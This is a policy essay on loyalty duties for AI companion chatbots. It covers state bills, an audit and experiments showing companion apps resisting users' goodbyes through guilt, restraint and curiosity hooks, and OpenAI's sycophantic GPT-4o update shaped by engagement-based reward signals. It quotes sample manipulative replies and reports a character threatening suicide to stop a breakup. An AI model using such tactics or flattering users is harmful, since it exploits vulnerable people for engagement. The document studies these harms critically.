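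The Senate tabled the amendment by 28 votes to 20, with every Republican present voting to table it and every Democrat voting against tabling (North Carolina General Assembly, *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #572*, 2026). Burgin voted with his party, although the amendment contained language he had written. The amendment covered so much else that it is hard to infer from the vote what senators think of a duty of loyalty. Kingdollar (2026), in *NC ban on ‘addictive’ social media for children under 14 one vote*, reported that Republicans were willing to consider Batch's ideas later.

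The Senate passed House Bill 301 unanimously the same day, without the amendment. According to Ungovr's *North Carolina*, the House rejected the Senate's version on June 23, and a conference committee began trying to reconcile the two versions. Ungovr's *North Carolina* still listed the bill as a proposal in mid-July.

Burgin's own bills appear to be stuck in committee. BillTrack50 lists S624's last action as a referral to the Senate Rules Committee in March 2025. The North Carolina General Assembly's text of S963 shows a referral to the same committee on May 4, 2026.

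### Virginia's duty of loyalty and how it disappeared

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), as Durant introduced it, set separate rules for companion chatbots and "widely used" chatbots. It required companies to verify users' ages and keep everyone under 18 off companion chatbots. The duty of loyalty applied only to widely used chatbots, meaning those that had at least a million monthly users worldwide and that minors in Virginia were reasonably likely to use.

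The provider of a small companion app owed no duty of loyalty because the app had too few users. A large provider could also avoid the duty if its age checks worked, because minors would then be unlikely to use the app. Adults who used companion apps might therefore have had less protection than adults who used a general assistant for tasks such as finding recipes.

The duty had five parts. Three protected both adults and children. A company had to identify users who were developing emotional dependence and take reasonable steps to reduce it, show crisis information to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and prevent the chatbot from falsely claiming to be human. The other two parts protected only minors. The company could not build features designed to help minors hide their chatbot use from their parents, or to make the chatbot "privilege the interests of the operator", its developer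 or a third party over those of the minor.

The rule about the operator's interests is the only one of the five that states a duty of loyalty in the ordinary legal sense. If Ruth were 16 and her app were large enough, she could argue that the company had designed the timed offer to put its revenue ahead of her interests. As an adult, she could not argue this. She could rely on the dependence rule, but only if she was becoming dependent, and that rule would not stop the company from selling to her.

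The Virginia General Assembly published a much stronger substitute for consideration on February 11. It gave companies a duty of loyalty to every user. A company could not design or operate a chatbot so that the company's interests materially conflicted with the user's, to the user's detriment, or build features designed to prioritize "engagement, revenue, or retention metrics" at the expense of users' well-being. The substitute also lowered the threshold to 500,000 monthly users, counted across all chatbots of a company and its affiliates, and removed the condition about minors' likely use.

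This is probably the best loyalty clause in either state's bills for a companion large enough to be covered. It covers Ruth's provider and its rival, because both designed their offers to raise revenue. Ruth would still have to show that the feature came at the expense of her well-being, but the harm would not have to be physical or financial. Her case would be stronger if the company's internal tests measured renewals and never checked how users were doing.

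Six days later, Durant replaced the text again on the Senate floor. The version the Virginia General Assembly recorded on February 17 has no duty of loyalty. It keeps the rules on dependence, crises and false claims to be human, and adds a pop-up every 30 minutes reminding users that they are not talking to a person. The Senate passed it the same day by 39 votes to 1.

On March 2 a House committee received another substitute. The Virginia General Assembly's text of it keeps the dependence rule and again has no duty of loyalty. The committee then postponed the bill to the 2027 session by voice vote, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026).

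In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026), the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, urged legislators to make sure they targeted "the actual harmful feature". The Senate's version does not quite do this, because it targets dependence, which is a result. Companies could still design for retention as long as they respond when a user becomes dependent. The February 11 text would have restricted the design itself.

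| Text | Who has to comply | Rule on conflicts of interest | Rule on emotional dependence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina S624 and S963 | Chatbot companies with over $100,000 in annual revenue or over 5,000 monthly US users | No design or data use that significantly conflicts with users' best interests | Detect and prevent it; no definition | Apparently still in Senate committees |
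| Virginia SB 796, as introduced | Operators of chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use | No features designed to put the company's interests above a minor's | Identify and reduce it; defined | Replaced |
| Virginia SB 796, February 11 substitute | Companies with at least 500,000 monthly users | No material conflict to any user's detriment | Identify and reduce it; defined | Replaced |
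| Virginia SB 796, as the Senate passed it | Companies with at least 500,000 monthly users | None | Identify and reduce it; defined | Postponed to 2027 |

Few other chatbot bills seem to use the language of loyalty. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated in May 2026, lists about 90 state bills and labels only S624 "Duty of Loyalty". It leaves out S963, so it may have missed others. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Its 19 categories of provisions include engagement optimization and humanlike design, but not loyalty. Most legislators appear to be regulating particular features, even where they share the concern behind the loyalty bills. For example, the findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026) warn that companions could lead to "emotional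 dependency" in minors.

### Who counts as emotionally dependent

North Carolina's bills don't define emotional dependence, so a company would have to guess what it must prevent. Under S963, the state's Department of Justice could define the term, because the bill would require it to adopt rules by January 2027. S624 doesn't require the department to adopt rules for the bill's loyalty duties.

Every version of Virginia's bill uses the same definition. A user is emotionally dependent if their behavior or statements show a pattern of relying on a chatbot as "a primary source of emotional support or social connection". The bill gives three examples:

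- the user says that the chatbot is their primary source of emotional support
- the user expresses distress at the prospect of losing access to it
- the user's patterns of use suggest that they are substituting it for human relationships

The definition is specific enough for a company to build a system around, but it doesn't depend on whether the reliance is harmful. Suppose Frank is 78, rarely leaves his apartment and has outlived most of his friends. He talks to a companion every morning and tells it that nobody else asks how he slept. He fits the definition even if those conversations are the best part of his day. A married man who talks to a companion for four hours a night and has stopped calling his brother may not fit it if his wife is still his main source of support, although the app is doing him more harm than Frank's is.

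The example about distress also covers too many people. Many users would be upset to lose a service they like, and a company that announced a daily time limit might provoke complaints that count as evidence of dependence. The bill requires a *pattern* of behavior or statements, so one angry message should not be enough, but a cautious company might still treat it as a warning sign because missing a dependent user could be expensive.

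### Monitoring users in order to protect them

A company can't detect dependence without watching its users. It would need to know how often Ruth opens the app, how long she stays, whether her use is growing and what she writes about the other people in her life. Virginia's third example would require even more information, because a company can't tell whether a chatbot is replacing someone's friends unless it knows something about those friends. The most intrusive way to do this would be to read every conversation and keep a psychological file on each user.

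North Carolina's collection duty does not rule out such monitoring. A company may collect the minimum it needs for a legitimate purpose, and complying with another part of the same law should count as such a purpose. A court could require the company to record session lengths before it analyzes users' confessions, or to delete the details once it has assessed the risk.

The bill's separate privacy rules are a bigger problem. Under S963, a company must de-identify all user-related data from conversations before storing or analyzing it. The bill defines de-identifying as removing everything that links a specific user to a particular interaction, and it lists deleting timestamps as one method. But dependence is a pattern in one person's behavior over time, so a company that can't connect Ruth's conversation on Tuesday with last month's can't tell that she is using the app more.

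Pseudonyms might solve only part of this problem. The bill accepts them as a form of de-identification if they are not linked to a user's identity, so software could follow "user 4417" over several weeks. But to help that user, the company would have to send something to Ruth's account, which would restore the link. Read strictly, the same rule would also stop a companion from remembering her brother's name from one day to the next. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a company would have to decide whether to follow the literal wording.

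The storage periods also conflict. A company must keep conversations that contain no sensitive information for at least 60 days, yet the next subsection requires companies that follow this rule to destroy messages after 30. The bill then applies the 30-day rule to chatbots in healthcare, mental health support and several other fields, so the drafters may have meant to limit it to those. Even then, a company that runs a mental health chatbot would have to keep a chat about the weather for at least 60 days and delete it after 30. Thirty days of messages might also be too little to show how someone's use has changed over several months.

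Virginia's bill avoids these contradictions mainly by placing few limits on what a company may do with conversations. As introduced, the bill said that its rule on alerting emergency services does not require an operator to collect additional information, but it did not say the same about checking users for dependence.

Neither state's legislation directly addresses what happens to the monitoring results. A law requiring companies to detect dependence would make many of them build software much like what Ruth's provider used to time its offer. North Carolina's influence and personalization duties might forbid using the results for sales. The version that Virginia's Senate passed has no comparable rule, so a company could identify its most dependent users, show them a message about taking breaks and then offer them an annual plan.

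Virginia's introduced bill already contained a safeguard that could be adapted for data about users' dependence. Under the bill, a company may use age verification data only to verify age, may not combine it with other information about the user, and must delete it within 24 hours. Dependence data would need to be kept longer, but a rule that companies may use it only to protect the user would remove most of the temptation to exploit it. A therapist also notices when a patient relies on her too heavily, and confidentiality matters because she has to know such things to do her job.

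### Whether a companion app could comply

A companion app could probably obey a law against emotional dependence, even though it sells attachment. North Carolina's dependence duty applies specifically to chatbots designed to provide companionship, which would make little sense if the bill were meant to ban them. A user can also be attached to a companion without relying on it as a main source of support.

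A company could therefore keep the companion's warm character and good memory but change the features around them. It could stop messaging users who have been away for a day, stop rewarding daily use, and have the companion show an interest in users' friends. If Ruth wrote that she hadn't spoken to anyone since Friday, the companion could talk to her about it and then suggest someone to call. Because such a law would put well-being ahead of retention, the company would probably earn less from its heaviest users.

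An app marketed as a user's only partner would have more trouble complying. The better it works as advertised, the more of its users will meet Virginia's definition. The company could link to support groups, but a character trained to be all a user needs would discourage people from using them, so the company would probably have to change the product fundamentally to comply.

Frank's case shows the opposite danger. His provider could comply by suggesting a local lunch club or offering to help him write to his niece, but he could ignore both. It could also comply by limiting his conversations to ten minutes, which would reduce his dependence but leave him alone for the rest of the morning. North Carolina's bill gives a court some basis for rejecting the time limit, because it treats the dependence duty as part of loyalty to the user's best interests and requires the company to prioritize his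 well-being. The Virginia Senate's text requires only "reasonable steps", and a company worried about penalties might decide a strict limit was safest.

North Carolina's bill requires companies to "prevent" dependence and Virginia's requires them to "reduce" it, but the duties are more similar than those words suggest because neither bill requires companies to guarantee a result. North Carolina's requires "reasonably effective" systems, so one dependent user would not prove a breach. Virginia's requires reasonable systems to detect developing dependence and reasonable steps to reduce it. A company could satisfy much of either duty by watching for the same signs and responding in the same way.

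The choice of verb would matter more before anyone becomes dependent. A company that must prevent dependence has to consider the risk when it designs a character, perhaps by testing whether a clingy personality makes new users withdraw from other people. One that must reduce dependence could release the character first and respond to the users who become attached. The bills also set different standards for those systems. If a company found that nearly all dependent users dismissed its well-designed message, it would struggle to call its system "reasonably effective" in North Carolina, but in Virginia it could at least argue that showing the message had been a reasonable step.

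The verb in Virginia's bill is more useful for users who already depend on a chatbot when a law takes effect. By then it is too late to prevent Frank's reliance on his companion, so the provider would have to help him find companionship elsewhere without taking the chatbot away.

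## Companion apps that discourage users from saying goodbye

Anyone can check how a companion app reacts when a user wants to leave by typing a goodbye and reading the reply. This is much easier than finding out, from outside the company, why Ruth's provider showed her an offer on a lonely Sunday night. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) typed 1,200 goodbyes across six apps. Five of the apps often tried to keep the user talking, so the researchers ran experiments to find out whether this worked.

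Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, and that on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Gazette that a company whose app earns money from engagement is tempted to exploit that moment.

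### What the apps replied

The researchers collected 200 replies from each of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. For each reply, they held a conversation of four exchanges, sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer. They used a new account or a fresh conversation so earlier chats could not affect the result. Two coders sorted the replies by hand into six tactics, and the researchers analyzed only the replies on which both agreed.

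PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, for an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, never did.

The most common tactic, which the researchers call premature exit, is also the mildest. It includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone. But about a quarter of the five apps' replies used some other tactic, such as guilt or a character grabbing the user's arm.

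### Whether it works

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a one-line version of the exchange, set in a fictional company's app, and rated on a 100-point scale whether they would consider giving up the app.

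| Tactic | Reply tested | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" and a reproach | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | A complaint that the user never answered | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
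| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. Every tactic tested kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The fear-of-missing-out hook worked best, keeping them for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a plain goodbye. The guilt message (emotional neglect) added about 26 seconds. The widely quoted finding that manipulation increased engagement up to 14-fold comes from comparing the hook's 3.6 messages with a baseline of less than a quarter of a message.

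The hook kept participants chatting because it made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. All five tactics also made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants were polite about it. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15.

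Guilt and restraint also carried the greatest risk for the company. When people rated whether it should be liable, both tactics scored about 76 out of 100, compared with 58 for a plain goodbye. But the 58 for a harmless message suggests that people weren't thinking hard about the law, and their answers don't predict what a court would decide.

The hook did not significantly raise any of these ratings. De Freitas says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarizes the research, reports that curiosity does less to keep users chatting when they sense an intent to manipulate. Competition between apps might therefore eliminate the crudest pleas and leave the ones that users don't notice.

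### Short trials and longer relationships

The paper's abstract describes the audit's goodbyes as "real farewells", but the researchers sent them. The participants who chatted with Jessie were paid and told when to say goodbye. None had known her for months, which may be why guilt did not explain anyone's decision to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users on Reddit who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion.

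The experiments measured how long users kept chatting and how many messages they sent, not whether anyone slept badly or saw their friends less. The researchers also could not tell whether the apps' pleas came from training, developers' instructions or neither.

The apps may have changed since the audit, which took place before the experiments of May and June 2025. There does not seem to have been a full replication, but Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five apps in November 2025. They told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's answer included "Wait, please don't go!" Replika's companion asked why. HiWaifu's character tried to make them feel a little guilty, then walked away, while Paradot sent only a picture of its character looking blank. One message per app can't establish a rate, but it shows that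 some companions still pleaded with users to stay.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The sample is small and the participants chose what to share, but their accounts suggest that similar tactics continue well into a relationship.

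### One guilt-inducing goodbye

Suppose Ruth tells her companion app that she is going to bed, and it replies with the guilt message from the experiment. She spends half a minute reassuring it, sleeps well and feels fine the next day.

If the app did this regularly, it would probably breach a general duty of loyalty. Ruth wants to go to bed and needs the sleep, so the plea serves neither her wishes nor her welfare, while the provider gains a longer session. The plea also raises a problem of candor, because the companion doesn't need her.

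The provider might answer that it never told the model to plead. A single such reply would look more like carelessness than disloyalty. But if a provider learns that its companion resists a third of all goodbyes and doesn't change it, the provider has chosen to benefit from the pleas. Flourish's 200 replies without such pleas suggest that the provider had an alternative. An outsider can measure how often a companion resists goodbyes without seeing how the provider trained the model.

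A regulator would have to read the conversation around a farewell as well as count the companion's pleas to stay, because the words alone don't always show whether the companion is serving the user. "One more thing" might only be a way to keep Ruth in the app, or it might introduce a useful reminder to set an alarm for a job interview. And if a user's goodbye suggests that she is about to kill herself, a loyal companion should try to keep her talking while it directs her to help.

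The influence clause in S963, the bill before the North Carolina General Assembly, requires a result against the user's best interests but does not mention harm. The experiment would be good evidence of influence because the researchers assigned the replies at random. The result in Ruth's case would be that she stayed in the chat. Her provider would argue that half a minute is too trivial to be against anyone's interests. A court might accept that argument for one evening, but less readily if it happened every night for a year.

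A single plea to stay would not breach the bill's dependence clause. But a companion that keeps telling users it needs them encourages the reliance the company must prevent, so a high rate of pleas would be strong evidence against the company.

Ruth would have a harder case under *South Carolina S 1037 (Protecting Children From Chatbots Act 2026)*. Like the loyalty clause that Virginia dropped, it covers only material conflicts of interest "to the user's detriment", so she would have to show how the half minute had harmed her.

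### What loyalty adds to unfair-practices law

Under US federal law, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission accepts that small losses to many people can amount to substantial injury, but its long-standing policy is that emotional harm alone ordinarily does not. Ruth could also have closed the app, so any injury may have been reasonably avoidable. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics fit the FTC staff's definition of dark patterns, which includes designs that impair consumers' autonomy, but a staff definition doesn't replace the statutory test.

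Ruth could call her companion's plea deceptive, since software does not need her company, but the provider would say that reasonable users know this. Her claim would be stronger if the plea led to a payment. Chen and Hiniker cite the FTC's case against Match Group, a dating company that used messages about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. The company is now subject to a permanent order. The AI boyfriend whose quarrels used up free messages is closer to that case than Ruth's companion is.

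European law might suit her better, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices that distort consumers' decisions and does not require a proven loss. Rauh and colleagues want legislators to update the directive's list of unfair practices to cover generative AI. They also suggest that companion apps' dark patterns may fall under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, although that ban requires significant harm.

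Under a duty of loyalty, a court would look first at what the provider gained. If an app answered a million goodbyes a day with the guilt message, and the effect matched the experiment's, it would gain about 7,000 hours of use a day, while the average user would lose less than half a minute. A court could order the provider to stop using the message without deciding whether that loss is an injury. Being able to act without finding an injury matters most for the fear-of-missing-out hook, because users who don't notice it won't complain. Legislators could also ban such tactics by name, as New York does for minors, but a provider could then invent one the ban doesn't cover.

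### Characters that are meant to be clingy

Some users want a companion that hates to see them leave. The app Linky has a category called "Yandere", a term from Japanese popular fiction for a character whose love becomes obsessive. Such characters may also have affected the farewell study's results. The researchers chose at random from popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some may have been popular because they were dramatic. But Replika, where users create a single companion, still resisted 31% of goodbyes.

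If Ruth knowingly chooses a possessive character, she has arguably given informed consent to its pleas. But one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study unknowingly chose such a character, which another user had based on a book she did not know. At first he seemed like a gentleman, but later he told her what to wear, and when she wanted to break up he threatened to kill himself. A clear label might have warned her about his jealousy, but a provider should not let any character use a suicide threat to keep a user from leaving.

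Even a user's informed consent should apply only within the story. Actors in a haunted house may block the corridor because visitors have paid for that, but they may not block the fire exit. A possessive character could beg Ruth to stay during a scene, then drop the act when she says plainly that she wants to stop. It should not plead with her when she tries to cancel her subscription or delete her account. The same limit should apply to the app's menus and buttons. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app, Cute AI, whose interface begs users not to leave the chat.

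The provider also remains responsible for the limits on a character's behavior. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) points out that users customize a companion only within limits that the provider sets and can change. Ruth may choose "jealous" from a menu, but the provider decides what a jealous character can do.

Her consent would mean less if she became dependent on the companion, because the pleas she once enjoyed might now be keeping her from leaving. North Carolina's dependence clause makes no exception for characters that users chose. If the provider could see that she was staying up later every night, it should ask her, out of character, whether she still wants a companion that begs her to stay.

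## Training a chatbot on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A companion chatbot can resist goodbyes even if its provider never told it to. Training is one likely cause. If a provider rewards a model for replies that keep people talking, and clingy replies do that, the model becomes clingier.

The best-documented case of training on user approval involves a general assistant, ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later asked its employees how the company had chosen that version.

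### How engagement gets into a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

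People can't rate every reply by hand, so companies train a separate "reward model" to predict the ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was to increase engagement. It could not train on engagement directly, because a statistic about many users doesn't show how to change a particular reply. It needed substitutes that could score individual replies.

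Its main substitute was human judgment. Trained annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and chose the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the gap between the scores predicts the choice:

chance that annotators prefer reply 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Two responses with equal scores each have an even predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices.

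Meta also learned from live users, training models to predict five of their reactions, including a thumbs-up, a "love" emoji and whether they would continue chatting within ten minutes. It used two of these predictions, the thumbs-up and the continued chat, to help select replies for training the next version. None of the five reactions shows whether the user was better off a month later.

Meta then ran seven-day A/B tests, which give a new version to a random group of users and compare them with people on the old one. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement, the best by 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. The rate at which the characters followed instructions also rose, from 59.2% to 84.8%.

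Finally, a company can set targets for retention, such as the share of users who return each day. Even if these targets play no part in training, the company selects for engagement when it builds several versions of a model and releases the one that brings back the most users.

### An invented example with two replies

Suppose Ruth tells her companion app that a friend has canceled dinner again. The model drafts two replies. Reply A says that she deserves better friends and that the companion will always be there. Reply B says that this sounds disappointing and asks whether her friend might be having a hard time. The numbers here are invented, and so is the provider's formula:

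score = quality + weight × chance that Ruth returns tomorrow

Reply A has a quality of 0.60 and a 0.70 chance of bringing her back. Reply B has a quality of 0.75 and a 0.40 chance.

| Weight on returning | Score of reply A | Score of reply B | Reply that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 0.99 | A |

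Reply A scores higher once the weight on retention exceeds 0.5, which is the gap in quality (0.15) divided by the gap in the chance of returning (0.30). If the gap in quality were only 0.03, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. So even a small weight on retention can decide the many cases in which two replies are about equally good.

Setting the weight on retention to zero might not protect Ruth either. The provider still has to measure quality, and if it relies on thumbs-up ratings, Ruth may well give one to reply A because it takes her side. If her approval raised A's quality score to 0.80, A would win even without any weight on retention.

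### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

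OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that the company tested several candidates and that one, which employees called HH, did best. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's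 accounts list "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but do not mention that HH brought people back more often.

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which it described as more balanced. The restoration took about 24 hours. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was a March release known as GG, one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had just called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

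GPT-4o's training also relied on user approval beyond the thumbs-up signal. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger ziyunli, describes training on the replies people preferred in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

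OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Return visits and advertising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. "Often," it wrote, "less time in the product is a sign it worked." But it said it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It told users that "our goals are aligned with yours", since people ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term.

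OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August 2025. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that this safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Asked about metrics on the technology podcast BG2Pod, Turley said he cared a lot about long-term retention and "would put all my points there".

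Advertising made the time users spend in ChatGPT harder to ignore, because longer conversations offer more chances to show advertisements. In December 2025 Altman delayed OpenAI's advertising plans to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). The delay was short, and in February Pillay (2026) reported in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’* that OpenAI had announced tests of ads in ChatGPT and that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, had resigned. Hitzig warned that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules".

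Some of the pressure may come from advertisers. A provider could try to solve the problem described in The Information's *OpenAI’s First Advertisers Can’t Prove ChatGPT Ads Work* by tailoring ads more closely to what users say, which with an AI companion would mean using what they told it in confidence.

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that undisclosed promotion inside an intimate conversation is wrong even when the sums are small, because people don't expect a sales pitch from someone they are confiding in. Figueroa's main example comes from the researcher Claire Boine. She had chosen friendship mode on Replika, but three minutes after she downloaded the app, her companion said it missed her and offered a selfie. The picture was blurred and sexually suggestive, and she would have had to subscribe to see it clearly.

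Figueroa would ban such promotion when the provider does not disclose it. The ban would cover a companion that casually recommends a sponsor's product, and perhaps the plea that came before Ruth's $70 offer. It would not stop the provider from training the companion to hold her attention while clearly labeled ads appear beside the chat. Preventing that would require a rule that covers training.

### Which metrics create a conflict

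Lange sorts the measures a provider might optimize by how they relate to the user's interests. A benefit signal tracks whether the user is better off, so loyalty requires optimizing it. A satisfaction measure, such as a thumbs-up, is an imperfect guide to the user's interests. Relying on it is at first a matter of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the provider knows the measure is misleading and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Retention and revenue metrics create a conflict of interest from the start, because they tie product decisions to the provider's own gain.

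On this account, adding the thumbs-up signal in April looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty. OpenAI misjudged what the ratings would do, then removed the update. Restoring GG is a closer case. Users continued to get a flattering model, but OpenAI reportedly restored it for its skill at math, science and coding, which also benefited them. HH raises the most serious question. If the people who approved it counted its higher rate of daily return in its favor, they had a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone was harmed. A court would need the company's internal records to determine whether they did.

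Under the fiduciary rule that Lange applies, a provider must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict so that it doesn't affect decisions. If it can't do that either, it must stop the conflicted activity. To neutralize a conflict, he proposes separating the teams responsible for retention from those that design the model's behavior, having independent reviewers examine the training, recording the reasons for decisions, and making identifiable people responsible for them.

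Correcting the model's output is not enough. The instructions OpenAI added that Sunday night may have made ChatGPT less flattering, but they did not change how the company would choose its next version.

Lange suspects that neutralizing will be harder here than in finance, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas engagement is part of what a chatbot's training rewards. Meta's system suggests that he is partly right. Meta could easily stop using its ten-minute prediction, because it comes from a separate model. Removing engagement from the annotators' choices would be much harder. Meta asked them to pick the more engaging reply and never asked which one would help the user more, so it would have to collect new judgments.

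Erickson stops short of a complete separation. A fiduciary provider could still pursue engagement, as long as that goal stayed subordinate to the user's best interests. In the example of Ruth's canceled dinner, the provider could compare the replies on quality alone and use the chance of her returning only to break a tie. Reply B would then win no matter how much the provider valued her return. This works only if "quality" means what is good for her, so a provider that measured quality by thumbs-up ratings would still have the same problem as the April update.

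### What each reading of loyalty would forbid

Balkin's con-artist standard, the bills that require some harm to the user (such as Virginia's February 11 substitute), and Lange's stricter account would treat these practices differently.

| Practice | Con-artist standard | Ban on conflicts that harm users | Lange's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on thumbs-up ratings | Allowed | Allowed, unless the provider puts approval ahead of users' well-being | Allowed with care; disloyal if the provider keeps a known fault to protect engagement |
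| Counting how many users return | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the count does not influence the model's design |
| Releasing the version that brings most users back | Allowed | Forbidden if it makes users worse off | Forbidden unless the provider neutralizes the conflict |
| Rewarding replies that make users return | Probably allowed | Forbidden if it makes users worse off | Forbidden unless the provider neutralizes the conflict |
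| Using a confession to time a sale | Forbidden | Forbidden if it makes the user worse off | Forbidden |

The con-artist standard would not restrict most engagement optimization, whereas Lange's account would apply to ordinary product development at nearly every consumer AI company. Under Lange's account, a company could still make a profit and consider commercial factors, but one that chooses between models by their retention rates would have to change how it chooses.

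The harm-based rule depends on evidence that engagement optimization makes people worse off. Langbein's proposal for trustees, applied to AI, would instead put the burden of proof on the provider. Both approaches would require evidence of how these products affect people over time.

### Trials of chatbot use and well-being

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

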